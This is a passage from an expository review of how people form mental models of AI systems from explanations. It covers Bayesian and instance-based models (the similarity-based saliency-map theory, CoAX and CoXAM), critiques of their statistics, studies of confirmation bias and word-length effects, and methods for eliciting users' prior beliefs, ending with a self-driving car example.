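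When there are two labels, the update multiplies the odds of "quill" against "toaster" by $\exp[\lambda(s_q - s_t)]$, where $s_q$ and $s_t$ are the two similarities. In the example this factor is $\exp(2)$, or about 7.4. Because only the difference between the similarities matters, a map with similarities of 0.5 and 0.9 would have the same effect as one with 0.2 and 0.6. The theory therefore cannot describe a reader who ignores a map because it resembles neither of the ones she had in mind.

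The model can, however, predict that an explanation will make the reader's prediction worse. Suppose the network correctly answered "toaster" but relied on an odd part of the picture, so the similarities are 0.3 for "toaster" and 0.5 for "quill". With the same prior and $\lambda$, the probability of "toaster" falls from 0.70 to 0.46, and the reader now expects the wrong answer, "quill", by a narrow margin.

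### Shepard's law of generalization

The exponential curve comes from research on generalization, which means using what one has learned about one thing to judge another. For example, someone who fell ill after eating a berry must decide whether a similar berry is safe. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) proposed that the probability of extending a response from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in a *psychological space*. Researchers build this space from people's responses, such as similarity ratings, so that things people find alike lie close together.

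Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise the reasoning behind the curve. The learner assumes that the berry belongs to a region of the space whose members all have the same consequence, but does not know the region's location or size. A close neighbour falls inside most of the regions that could contain the berry, while a distant neighbour falls inside only the large ones. Averaging over the possible regions gives a curve that drops steeply at first and then levels off.

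Most of the early evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli such as geometric shapes, colours and Morse code signals. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 605,019 judgements about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were, and others judged how likely one animal was to have a made-up enzyme, given that another animal had it.

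An exponential curve fitted the similarity ratings better than a straight line, explaining 85% of the variance for animals and 58% for fruits, compared with 78% and 44%. For the enzyme question, which is closer to an inference, the advantage was only about two percentage points in each category. A quadratic curve fitted nearly as well as the exponential throughout, so the results are stronger evidence that the curve levels off than that it is exponential.

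Marjieh and colleagues derived their distances from people's judgements, whereas Yang and colleagues calculated theirs from the pixels of the saliency maps. Shepard's law therefore does not guarantee that Yang and colleagues' likelihood has the right shape. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) investigates a closely related judgement, whether a saliency map captures a given object, and how the map's characteristics and visual design influence it. Changing a map's colours does not change its cosine similarity, so the 2022 theory could not explain any effect of colour.

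### Measuring the prior and the projected maps

The study used 89 photographs from 30 categories, and ResNet-50 had classified 30 of the photographs correctly. Participants always chose between the true label and one alternative. If the network had misclassified the photograph, the alternative was the label it had given, and if it had been correct, the alternative was the category it most often confused with the true one.

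The prior came from the answers of the 41 control participants. If 70% of them expected "toaster", the prior for "toaster" was 0.70. The test was whether the theory could predict the answers of the 46 people who saw saliency maps. Both counts exclude people who finished too quickly, 9 of the 50 in the control group and 13 of the 59 in the saliency-map group.

Other participants supplied the projected maps by drawing on a blurred copy of each photograph. After exclusions, 65 people drew for the true label and 72 for the alternative. The researchers averaged the drawings for each label and photograph, so the theory predicts a group's answers, not any one person's.

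For the true label, one drawing group had to enclose the named object. For the alternative label, the other group had to enclose the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to when it decided that the picture contained the named object. This is a sensible way to get a drawing for a label that few people would choose themselves. But the theory is about the explanation people would give for their own judgement, and neither group was quite asked for that. A person might justify "toaster" by pointing to the slots alone, and her guess about a robot's reasons might not match her own reasons.

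The researchers also excluded people whose drawings were far from the group average, because their pilot study suggested that such people had not been paying attention. This removed 95 of 160 people from the true-label group and 8 of 80 from the other group. Some of those excluded may have been paying attention but had a different idea of what mattered, in which case the averages make people look more alike than they are.

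The original threshold was even stricter and would have excluded 82% and 65% of the two groups. The researchers relaxed it after collecting the data, their only departure from their preregistered plan. Their results with the original threshold were almost the same.

### Six predictions

Yang and colleagues preregistered six hypotheses, and the data supported all of them:

1. *People expect the network to judge as they do.* The control group usually chose the true label.
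2. *Explanations help more when the network is wrong.* Maps raised fidelity on errors but slightly lowered it on correct classifications.
3. *The theory reproduces this pattern.* It predicted a gain of 12 percentage points on errors and a loss of about 2 on correct classifications, close to the observed 14 and 3.
4. *The full theory predicts people better than their prior alone.*
5. *Cosine similarity works better than the L1 distance*, which adds up the absolute differences between two maps, pixel by pixel.
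6. *A likelihood that keeps falling as the maps become less alike works better than one that does not.* For the alternative, the researchers used a symmetric Beta distribution, a curve that treats a similarity of 0.2 exactly like one of 0.8.

The third result is encouraging because the theory's inputs don't include whether the network was right. The network's errors can affect the theory's predictions only through the mismatch between the network's map and people's drawings. The researchers fitted $\lambda$ to the explanation group's answers, but a single number applied to every photograph could not by itself produce a gain on errors and a loss elsewhere.

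For the last three hypotheses, the researchers used *leave-one-out cross-validation*. They fitted $\lambda$ on 88 photographs, predicted the explanation group's answers to the remaining one and squared the error, then repeated this for every photograph. The table shows how much higher each reduced model's average squared error was than the full theory's.

| Reduced model | Extra squared error | 95% confidence interval | p |
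|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.024 | 0.006 |
| L1 distance | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.010 | 0.02 |
| Beta likelihood | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 | 0.003 |

These differences are hard to interpret without knowing how large the errors themselves were. The change in fidelity from the control group to the explanation group averaged 8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 17. This implies an average squared error of about 0.035 (0.08² + 0.17²) for the prior-only model, so the full theory's must have been about 0.021. Taking square roots, the typical error in predicting the share of people who choose a label fell from about 19 percentage points to about 15. The theory improves the predictions, but they are still far off for many photographs.

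### The correlation of 0.86

The paper's most prominent result is a rank correlation of 0.86, across the 89 photographs, between the fidelity the theory predicted and the fidelity people achieved. A rank correlation measures how well two lists agree on the order of their items. Yang and colleagues say in the paper that they did not preregister this analysis, but they label it "H7" on their conference poster, alongside the six preregistered hypotheses.

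The theory starts from the control group's answers to the same photographs, which would correlate with the explanation group's answers even if nobody had looked at a map. The paper does not report that correlation, but the published averages, the spread of the changes and the regression results together give an estimate of roughly 0.8 (Pearson). This is not strictly comparable with the 0.86, which is a rank correlation, but it suggests that the control group's answers account for most of the 0.86.

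Measuring fidelity also makes a high correlation easier to obtain, because people tend to predict the true label. In the control group, fidelity averaged 86% when the network was right and 33% when it was wrong. Any model with the same tendency will predict high fidelity for most of the 30 correctly classified photographs and lower fidelity for most of the 59 misclassified ones, whatever its assumptions about saliency maps.

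The theory can therefore rank photographs by how well people will predict the network's output, which is useful to a developer who wants to know where users will go wrong. To show that the theory predicts the effect of an explanation, the researchers would have to correlate the predicted *change* in fidelity with the observed change, and the paper does not report this correlation.

### The minimum test

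Yang and colleagues call the comparison with the prior a "natural minimum criterion" for any theory of explanation. The prior-only model assumes that people learn nothing from the explanation. If a theory cannot predict better than this model, its account of learning adds nothing to what a developer could find out by asking people beforehand what they expect. The same baseline would be useful in evaluating other explainee models, since a model that starts from accurate priors can appear to predict well even if it is wrong about how people learn.

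Passing the test is a modest achievement. By the paper's averages, saliency maps moved people away from the true label by about 10 percentage points across the 89 photographs. A rule that ignored the map and always subtracted 10 points from the control group's figure for the true label would reduce the squared error by about 0.01, which is most of the 0.014 reduction that the full theory achieved.

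The researchers conclude that their likelihood captured how people updated their beliefs in response to specific explanations. The comparison with the prior does not establish this, because a general increase in doubt could account for much of the gain over the prior. A stronger baseline would include such an increase. Another option would be to test the theory with drawings from the wrong photographs, which should remove its advantage if the match between map and drawing is what matters.

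### What the ablations establish

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a model to see whether its predictions get worse. The result depends as much on the replacement as on the original part.

Replacing cosine similarity with the L1 distance increased the squared error by 0.005, while removing the likelihood altogether increased it by 0.014, so the L1 model kept almost two-thirds of the improvement over the prior. Yang and colleagues describe cosine similarity as a comparison of features and L1 as a less natural comparison of pixels, but both formulas add up values pixel by pixel. Yang and colleagues also scaled the maps differently for the two measures. The result favours cosine similarity for comparing these maps, but it does not show that people compare maps feature by feature.

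The Beta likelihood was a weak alternative to compare with Shepard's law. Depending on its parameter, it is highest either at middling similarities or at the two extremes, so a better match is never consistently better evidence. When the parameter is 1, the curve is flat and the model becomes the prior-only model. The two models had about the same error, so the maps probably added almost nothing to the Beta model's predictions. Hardly anyone would expect a closer match to count against a label, so ruling this out does little to support Shepard's law. A straight line or a quadratic curve would have been a stronger test.

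None of the three comparisons tests the central claim that people judge a map against an explanation of their own. A participant might look at the brightest part of the map and choose the label it fits better, without imagining how she would justify either label. The drawings would predict her answer equally well, because they record which parts of the picture people associate with each label. Researchers could distinguish between these two accounts by having the same people draw and predict. If people compare the map with their own explanation, their own drawings should predict their answers better than other people's drawings.

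### Predicting which maps will mislead

The 33 photographs on which saliency maps lowered fidelity can show whether the theory is able to identify harmful explanations in advance. Yang and colleagues write that the full model could capture changes in fidelity across the whole range of explanations, including poor ones, but they do not report how many of the 33 it identified or how often it wrongly flagged others as harmful.

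The number 33 is uncertain because, with 41 people in one group and 46 in the other, fidelity on a single photograph can easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance. Some of those 33 maps may have been harmless, and some harmful maps may have been missed. A larger sample for each photograph would give a much clearer test of whether the theory can identify harmful maps.

The theory also requires a lot of data to apply. For every photograph, it needs a measured prior and a set of human drawings for each label. The researchers tested 240 people in the drawing experiment and 50 in the control group to obtain these, but only 59 to measure the effect of the maps directly. For a single set of maps, a user study therefore needs fewer participants than the prediction.

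The balance could change if a developer wanted to compare many saliency methods on the same photographs, because the drawings and priors do not depend on the method. Yang and colleagues expect their theory to be reusable in this way, but they tested only one method. People might give more weight to some kinds of map than to others, and each kind would then need its own $\lambda$. The researchers also suggest that software might one day approximate the human drawings, though its output would need testing against real drawings before anyone relied on it.

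### Text and tables

Nobody, including its developers, seems to have published a replication of the full theory. Yang and colleagues believe it could extend to text and tables, using similarity measures from the psychology of those domains, but they leave testing this to future research.

In text, a saliency map highlights words to convey their importance scores, but readers do not always perceive those scores accurately. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that word length, sentence length and repeated exposure affected how important people thought a word was. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that highlighting a word's neighbors also affected this judgment. The 2022 theory feeds the map's raw values into the similarity formula. A version for text would have to model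 how people perceive those values before modeling how they compare them with their own expectations.

It would also have to explain why highlighting may not help at all. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of texts of up to 175 words, people did worse with machine-made saliency maps than with human-made ones, and worse with either than with no explanation. If readers only needed an explanation that resembled their own, the human-made maps should have worked better. The theory could still be right, because it predicts harm whenever a map looks more like a reader's own explanation for the wrong answer than for the right one. To find out whether that happened, researchers would need readers' own highlighting for each possible answer.

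Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, modelled how people predict an AI's output from tabular data with a few attributes, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. They cite the 2022 theory as earlier work but do not test it. Like that theory, their model uses an exponential function of distance, but it applies the function to the distance between the present case and cases the person remembers. In the model, the person predicts the label that the most similar remembered cases had, gives older memories less weight, and forgets some cases completely. They report that their models matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning substitutes did.

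To design the model, the researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output. Some saw bars that showed how much each attribute mattered and which label it supported. All the students who saw these signed bars came to add up the bars on each side and choose the label with the larger total. They could do this without knowing how they would have explained the decision themselves. The saliency maps in the 2022 study showed which regions the network had used but not which label those regions supported, so people had to work that out themselves. Comparing an explanation with one's own may therefore matter mainly when the explanation doesn't show which label the evidence supports.

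## Do people reason from explanations in the way Bayesian models assume?

Bayes' rule doesn't specify the steps by which a person gets from an explanation to a conclusion. A model of an *ideal learner* gives only the conclusion that the prior and the evidence justify. A *process model* describes those steps: which parts of the explanation a person looks at, what she remembers and how she combines this information.

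People who reach the same posterior through different reasoning can respond differently when conditions change. Suppose two people both think there is a 75% chance that an AI will classify a wine as high quality. One has added up the bars in a feature attribution, while the other remembers a similar wine. If the bars disappear from the screen, the first person has little basis for a prediction, but the second can reason as before.

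### Predicting from remembered cases

CoAX, the model by Rawshan and colleagues in which people predict from remembered cases, is a process model. The theory behind it is known as *instance-based learning*. Someone learning how an AI classifies wines stores the wines she has seen, together with the AI's answers. When she sees a new wine *x*, each remembered wine *x′* gets a weight:

$$S(x, x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x,\,x') + A}, \qquad A = -0.5 \ln \Delta t$$

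Here $d$ is the distance between the attributes of the two wines, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly a memory loses influence as the wines become less alike. The *activation*, $A$, falls with $\Delta t$, the time since she stored the memory, so a memory four times as old counts half as much. If the activation is below a threshold, $\rho$, she cannot retrieve the memory at all. The probability that she predicts label *y* is the share of the total weight that belongs to remembered wines with that label:

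$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{x':\, y' = y} S(x, x')}{\sum_{x'} S(x, x')}$$

With $\alpha$ = 10, $\rho$ = -2.5 and four invented memories, the calculation looks like this:

| Remembered wine | AI's label | Distance | Time since stored | Activation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Type 1 | 0.10 | 4 | -0.69 | 0.184 |
| B | Type 2 | 0.05 | 25 | -1.61 | 0.121 |
| C | Type 2 | 0.20 | 9 | -1.10 | 0.045 |
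| D | Type 2 | 0 | 400 | -3.00 | forgotten |

Type 1 has 0.184 of the total weight of 0.350, so the person predicts it with a probability of 53%. The AI classified wine D, which has exactly the same attributes as the new wine, as Type 2. An ideal learner who knew that the AI always treats identical inputs alike would be certain of Type 2. If this person had retrieved wine D, its weight of 0.05 would have raised her probability of Type 2 to only 54%.

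Without forgetting and fading, the second formula would be a form of Bayes' rule. The prior for each label would be its share of the remembered cases, and the likelihood would be the new case's average similarity to the remembered cases with that label. A process model and an ideal-learner model can therefore make the same predictions, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. CoAX differs from an ideal-learner model mainly in the limits it puts on memory and attention.

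### Four strategies

The 20 students who thought aloud for the researchers predicted the AI's output for each case, first without an explanation and then, in most sessions, with one. Afterwards they saw the AI's answer. Some explanations were the signed bars described earlier. Others were *importance* bars, which show how much an attribute mattered but not which label it supported. The researchers found four strategies in the transcripts:

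| Strategy | What the person does | When students used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Picks a few attributes that seem to separate the labels in general and recalls cases with similar values | With no explanation, or after giving up on a confusing one |
| Salient features | Picks the attributes with the longest bars in the present case and recalls cases with similar values | With importance bars |
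| Attribution sum | Works out which label each attribute supports and adds up the bars on each side | With signed bars, and sometimes with importance bars |
| Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the bars and ignores the attributes' values | With importance bars |

Importance categorisation is a mistake because how much an attribute matters depends on its value. One student decided that a wine was Type 1 whenever "Vinegar Taint" had a longer importance bar than alcohol. An ideal learner who understood the bars would never do this, so a model of such a learner could not predict the error or help a designer prevent it.

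### From a feature attribution to a prediction

CoAX describes the attribution sum with one formula:

$$P(\text{Type 2}) = \sigma\left(\zeta \sum_r a_r\, y_r\right)$$

The length of the bar for attribute *r* is $a_r$, and $y_r$ is +1 if the attribute supports Type 2 and -1 if it supports Type 1. The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The parameter $\zeta$ sets how strongly the person responds to the total.

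For example, a wine might have bars of 0.6 for alcohol and 0.1 for sulphates, both towards Type 2, and a bar of 0.3 for vinegar taint towards Type 1. The total is 0.6 + 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.4. With $\zeta$ = 2.8, about the average that the researchers later estimated, the person predicts Type 2 with a probability of 75%. If she sees only importance bars, she has to remember the directions. If she wrongly recalls that this level of alcohol points to Type 1, the total becomes -0.8 and her probability of predicting Type 2 drops to 10%.

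This strategy also gives the same result as Bayes' rule when the priors are equal and each bar is treated as independent evidence, because Bayes' rule then amounts to adding up the evidence on a logarithmic scale. Predictions made while signed bars are visible therefore cannot show whether someone is weighing hypotheses or just comparing red with blue. The students' comments while working suggest that they were just comparing colors. One of them chose a label because "there is more blue".

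### The test on 335 people

To test CoAX on a larger group, the researchers ran an online study with 335 people, after excluding 165 who failed questions about the interface. Each participant worked with data on wine quality, forest type or income, with five attributes per case and two possible labels. Some saw no explanations, some saw importance bars and some saw signed bars. In each of two sessions, they trained on 10 cases with feedback and then made 36 predictions without it. Those who had trained with explanations could see them for half of these predictions.

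On the forest data, people who could see signed bars matched the AI 94.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% for importance bars and 58.0% for no explanation. When the researchers hid the signed bars, the match rate fell to 56.6%. These participants had learned to read the bars, apparently without learning anything useful about the AI. On the income data, however, people who had trained with signed bars still matched the AI 79.7% of the time without them, compared with 68.4% for people who had never seen an explanation.

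For each session, the researchers fitted the candidate strategies to the participant's answers and kept the one that scored best. Random guessing was the best fit for 14.2% of participants, who were left out of the comparison of strategies. While signed bars were visible, everyone else matched the attribution sum. With importance bars, 37–39% matched the attribution sum, 22–35% sensitive features, 18–37% salient features and 3–7% importance categorisation, depending on the dataset. As many as a third of the participants shown importance bars thus answered as if they were ignoring the explanation.

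The researchers also compared CoAX with three machine-learning proxies: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar cases) and a small neural network. The table gives two scores, and lower is better for both. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lower when a model gave a higher probability to the answers people chose. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is based on the same measure but adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The last row is a calculation for comparison and does not come from the paper.

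| Model | No explanation: NLL | BIC | Importance bars: NLL | BIC | Signed bars: NLL | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.61 | 27.7 | 0.60 | 27.4 | 0.58 | 26.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 26.7 | 0.59 | 27.0 | 0.46 | 22.3 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 27.7 | 0.60 | 27.4 | 0.43 | 21.3 |
| CoAX | 0.47 | 26.0 | 0.38 | 25.8 | 0.31 | 25.7 |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 25.0 | 0.69 | 25.0 | 0.69 | 25.0 |

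### How much the fit establishes

CoAX has the best likelihood in every condition. With signed bars, it typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of about 73%, compared with about 65% for the neural network. But its BIC with signed bars is 25.7, clearly worse than that of the nearest-neighbour classifier or the neural network. With only 18 answers per fit, the BIC adds 2.9 points for each parameter, and the published figures imply that the researchers counted about five parameters for CoAX here and two for each proxy.

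By the same measure, a model that guesses at random scores better than CoAX's average in all three conditions, probably because 18 answers are too few to justify so many adjustable parameters for each person. The participants themselves were not guessing at random, since those who could see signed bars matched the AI between 84% and 95% of the time.

This also makes the 14.2% figure uncertain. The researchers chose the strategy with the lowest BIC, so if random guessing had counted as having no parameters, no session could have scored above 25.0. The averages are higher, so the published scores must include some penalty that the coin toss in the table does not have. With a different penalty, a different share of people would have counted as guessing.

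A more basic weakness is that the researchers chose CoAX's strategy and parameters for each session using the same 18 answers they then scored it on. They also tuned the proxies' settings to human answers, but trained the proxies themselves on the AI's labels, so CoAX had more freedom to adapt to each person. The paper reports no test on human answers left out of the fitting. Since everyone completed two sessions, the researchers could have fitted the model to one and predicted the answers in the other.

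Rawshan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.988 between the average scores of people and those of simulated participants. They simulated the participants using strategies and parameters fitted to the same people, so a close match is not surprising. A correlation also ignores any constant gap between the two sets of scores. On the income data, the simulated participants scored 3 to 8 percentage points lower than people in all five conditions. The 15 averages in the paper's appendix, which cover all three datasets, give a correlation of about 0.95. That is still high enough for a rough ranking of explanation formats on these datasets, but it is not evidence that CoAX would predict scores for a new group of people or a new format.

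The researchers chose datasets they expected people to know little about and gave the labels neutral names such as "Type 1". This makes learning easier to study but removes most of a prior's influence. In the photograph experiments, people's expectations about barns and toasters accounted for much of how they answered. CoAX's retrieval formula does not include such expectations, because it bases every prediction on cases seen during the study. The largest gap on the income data, 8 points, was for people without explanations, who may have used what they already knew about education and earnings.

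### Rules, weights and the cost of thinking

CoAX fits each session with one strategy, although a person might switch from one case to the next. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) addresses this with a second model, CoXAM. The paper compares two explanations of an AI's overall behaviour: a small decision tree ("rules") and a list of numbers to multiply the attributes by ("weights").

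In think-aloud sessions, 24 students used three strategies for forward simulation. Students given weights either did rough arithmetic or relied on an impression of which attributes favored which answer. Students given rules traced a path through the tree. In *counterfactual simulation*, a person changes one attribute to make the AI give the other answer. Some students did the arithmetic backwards, some adjusted an attribute by feel, some moved a value across a threshold in the tree, and some repeated a change they had made earlier.

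CoXAM chooses among these strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

$$V = U - \gamma T$$

In forward simulation, $U$ is the probability of a correct prediction, $T$ is the expected time in seconds, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per second. Suppose tracing the rules gives a 70% chance of being right in 9 seconds, and using the weights gives 73% in 11 seconds. With a penalty of 0.01 per second, using the weights scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.61. With a penalty of 0.02, tracing the rules scores higher, at 0.52 to 0.51. This reintroduces a kind of ideal reasoner, one who makes the best use of limited time and memory. Her answers can be reasonable even when they are worse than the evidence allows.

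The main study had 340 participants, and the researchers excluded 300 more who failed the comprehension questions, so the results describe people who could already read the explanations fairly well. Participants saw rules, weights or a mixture for six-attribute data on wine or mushrooms. They made 40 forward predictions and then 40 counterfactual changes, some with the explanation visible and some without.

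Neither rules nor weights were better in every case. For mushrooms, people who could see the rules predicted the AI's output correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for weights. For wine, when the explanation was hidden, people did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). Hiding the rules made these predictions less accurate on both datasets, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. In CoXAM, following the rules from memory requires recalling an attribute, a threshold and a branch at every step of the decision tree, while a general impression of the weights is still useful after some forgetting.

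Counterfactual changes were harder. On wine, participants succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. On mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the two formats. A Bayesian model's posterior over "Type 1" and "Type 2" for one wine does not determine which attribute a person would change, so a model of counterfactual simulation must also include the person's beliefs about how the AI treats other wines.

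On the forward task, CoXAM had a better likelihood than every proxy, and a better BIC in five of the six combinations of dataset and explanation. The exception was the mushroom dataset with rule explanations, where a proxy that followed the displayed tree with occasional random mistakes had a BIC of 47.1, compared with 52.5 for CoXAM (lower is better). A detailed theory of people's reasoning may be unnecessary when they can read off the answer. Across 12 conditions, simulated and human accuracy correlated at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points.

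The counterfactual results are weaker, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 5.5 points. The researchers also tested how well CoXAM predicted which attribute people would change, compared with a simple rule that picks attributes in proportion to their overall importance to the AI. CoXAM had the lower BIC in all six combinations, but its published scores include no penalty for its three fitted parameters. With a penalty for all three, the simple rule would have the lower BIC in four of the six. One of the three parameters mainly affects how far people move an attribute, and with a penalty for only the other two, CoXAM would still have a slightly lower BIC in all six. As with CoAX, the researchers scored the model on the answers they had used to fit it.

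CoXAM also estimates that people who had seen rules reused an earlier change in about 43% of counterfactual trials. This estimate comes from the fitted model rather than direct observation, so it is only as reliable as the model.

### Uneven changes of belief

Neither CoAX nor CoXAM was built to test whether people give contradictory evidence the weight it deserves, but studies of people's beliefs about the world come closer to testing this. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 people decided whether to lend money to strangers, given ten traits of each borrower. They first decided alone, then with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then alone again. One group also saw bars showing how much each trait had contributed to the prediction.

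While the bars were visible, people shifted their attention toward the traits that the explanations showed as important. They gave a borrower's competitiveness more than three times as much weight as the group that saw only predictions did, and patience nearly twice as much. People had at first relied most on agreeableness, which hardly affected the AI, and its weight fell by 45%. So the explanations influenced people's decisions, broadly as one would hope if the AI was right.

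The lasting changes were less even. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people adjusted their beliefs with a *confirmation bias*, accepting information that agreed with their views more readily than information that conflicted with them. They warn that misconceptions can therefore persist and even accumulate. They also ran a study in which 153 property professionals estimated apartment prices, to see whether the results held for experts and to examine the asymmetry more closely.

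A strong prior alone does not account for confirmation bias. Suppose someone is 80% sure that patient borrowers repay more often. An explanation that is three times as probable if she is right as if she is wrong should raise her confidence to 92%, and an equally strong explanation against her view should lower it to 57%. Under Bayes' rule, she should therefore change her confidence almost twice as much when the evidence contradicts her, whereas someone with a confirmation bias tends to change it more when the evidence supports her.

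However, people may not find explanations that contradict their beliefs as strong as those that confirm them. Participants in the lending study expected the AI to be right only about 71% of the time, so they had some reason to doubt a surprising explanation. They could also accept that the AI relied on competitiveness without believing that competitiveness predicts repayment. The working-paper version of *Expl(AI)ned* presents confirmation bias as an interpretation of the asymmetry, which seems appropriately cautious.

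### Irrelevant properties of words

Other errors arise before people weigh the evidence, so they can mislead even a reader who then reasons perfectly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 50 people each read 150 sentences from reviews, with darker colouring on words that supposedly mattered more to an AI. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the AI. The researchers assigned the colours at random, so colour was the only information about importance.

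Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, as it should, but word length and sentiment also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be because longer words fill a larger coloured area. Ratings were also higher for strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that people were partly rating how important the word would have been to them rather than to the model. One participant gave a strongly coloured full stop only 3 out of 7 because she could not see why it should matter.

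Two other versions of the original study confirmed the effect of word length. One was in German, with 25 people and a fact-checking task, and the other was in English, with 60 people and colours from a real attribution method. The effect of sentiment was statistically significant only in the original study, so the evidence that people substitute their own opinion is weaker. Jacovi and colleagues again found an effect of word length with Wikipedia texts, whether the importance scores were random or computed.

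### When a Bayesian model can fail

A defender of Bayesian models can accept all these findings and explain each one through the prior or the likelihood. People who underrate a coloured full stop have a prior that AIs, like people, ignore punctuation. Word length affects the likelihood, because readers update on the importance they perceive. Someone who relies on recent cases may believe that the AI changes over time, and someone who resists contradiction may distrust the explainer. Several of these suggestions are plausible and can improve a model.

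However, this reply works for any single change of belief. When a person's probability for "flagpole" rises from 0.20 to 0.60, a likelihood ratio of 6 fits exactly. If it had fallen to 0.06, a ratio of about one quarter would have fitted just as well. For any prior and posterior strictly between 0 and 1, some ratio connects them. If researchers work out the likelihood from the same answer they want to explain, no answer can count against the model.

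The reply can be tested when the likelihood is fixed independently of the responses being explained. For instance, the similarity-based theory of saliency maps used one parameter for all photographs and predicted responses to ones left out of the fitting. Researchers can also change the display. In the text study, bar charts removed the effect of word length, as one would expect if the effect came from how people saw the coloured words. If people had believed that longer words matter more to AIs, the effect should have remained.

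The effect of recency can be tested in a similar way. If people favour recent cases because they think the AI may have changed, convincing them that it has not should make the order of the cases irrelevant. Under CoAX, order would still matter because older memories would still fade. The CoAX study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers took the rate of fading from earlier work and did not estimate it.

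Researchers can test even a Bayesian account that relies on distrust. Suppose that the person who was 80% sure rises to 92% after a supporting explanation but falls only to 73% after a contradictory one. A Bayesian can describe her by assuming that she finds contradictory explanations less informative. But a consistent reasoner's present belief must equal the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is before she sees the explanation. If these are the only two possible outcomes, she must expect a contradiction about 63% of the time. Researchers could ask her which outcome she expects, and if she says support, no fixed prior and likelihood can describe her.

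Process models can be hard to refute for much the same reason. A researcher who can choose among several strategies for each session, and add a new one when none fits, can describe almost any set of answers afterwards. CoAX and CoXAM are less open to this problem because their strategies came from students who described what they were doing before the main studies began. But neither model has yet been tested by fixing a person's strategy first and then predicting that person's later answers.

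## How can one find out what a particular person already believes about an AI system?

A Bayesian model of an explainee starts from prior beliefs. In the 2022 theory of saliency maps, these came from the average answers of a control group, but an explainer that serves one doctor or one driver needs to know that person's own prior beliefs. To identify these, researchers record some behaviour, such as a choice, a number or a sentence, and infer a belief that could have produced it.

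### Ways of asking

| Method | What it yields | How asking may change the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an explanation | What the person expects the system to do in one case, but not why or how firmly | Little, unless the person then learns the right answer |
| Stated probability | How firmly the person expects it | A vague hunch becomes a number that the person may stick to |
| Questionnaire | Which of the listed beliefs the person accepts | The list may suggest beliefs the person did not have |
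| Diagram | Which parts of the system the person thinks affect which others | Drawing may lead the person to invent missing connections |
| Think-aloud protocol | What the person attends to, and in what order | Putting reasons into words may lead the person to revise them |
| Inference from choices or dialogue | A belief that would account for what the person did or said | Little from asking, but an explainer's own remarks also teach |

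The last column lists risks that follow from how the methods work, and some of them may be small in practice.

In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) describe the strengths and weaknesses of several methods for assessing mental models and leave the choice to the researcher, whereas they offer finished rating scales for other things that XAI researchers want to measure. Dodge and Burnett (2020) noted that many methods on an earlier list by Hoffman and colleagues were essentially qualitative.

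This is a drawback for anyone who needs a number for Bayes' rule, but numbers are of little use until the researcher knows which hypotheses the person has in mind. A driver who has never heard of automatic emergency braking gives no probability to "the emergency system stopped the car", and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. A think-aloud transcript or a diagram might reveal that the driver lacks this hypothesis. A multiple-choice question that listed emergency braking among the answers would introduce it, and the researcher would then be measuring a belief that the question had created.

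### A car that stopped for a different reason

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, combined several of these methods. A planner, a neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving, chose their test car's path. They replaced its last layer with CW-Net, which classifies the situation using concepts such as "close to another vehicle" and then chooses a path from those concepts alone. A screen in the car showed the probability the network assigned to each concept.

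On a private track, the researchers recorded what the safety drivers said aloud before and after considering the concepts, and what they predicted the car would do if something changed. Three situations took the drivers by surprise:

| What the car did | What the driver first believed | What the screen showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped short of a passenger pick-up zone | It stopped because of the zone | "Close to another vehicle" | The driver moved it away from some parked cars, and it drove on |
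| Braked beside a traffic cone | It braked because of the cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none | The researchers removed the cone, and it braked again |
| Stopped for a cyclist | It had detected the cyclist | Less than 1% for "close to cyclist" | The driver began later tests at lower speeds |

The driver's first belief about the cyclist comes from MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. It led to correct predictions because the car stopped every time. However, the planner was not configured to take cyclists into account and chose paths that would have hit one, so the car stopped only because a separate backup system applied the brakes. In a forward simulation, the driver would have had perfect fidelity despite a badly mistaken mental model.

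One can expose such a mistake by asking a question that people with the rival beliefs would answer differently, such as what the car will do once the cone is gone. Someone who blames the cone expects the car to drive on, while someone who thinks the planner is detecting a vehicle that isn't there expects it to brake again.

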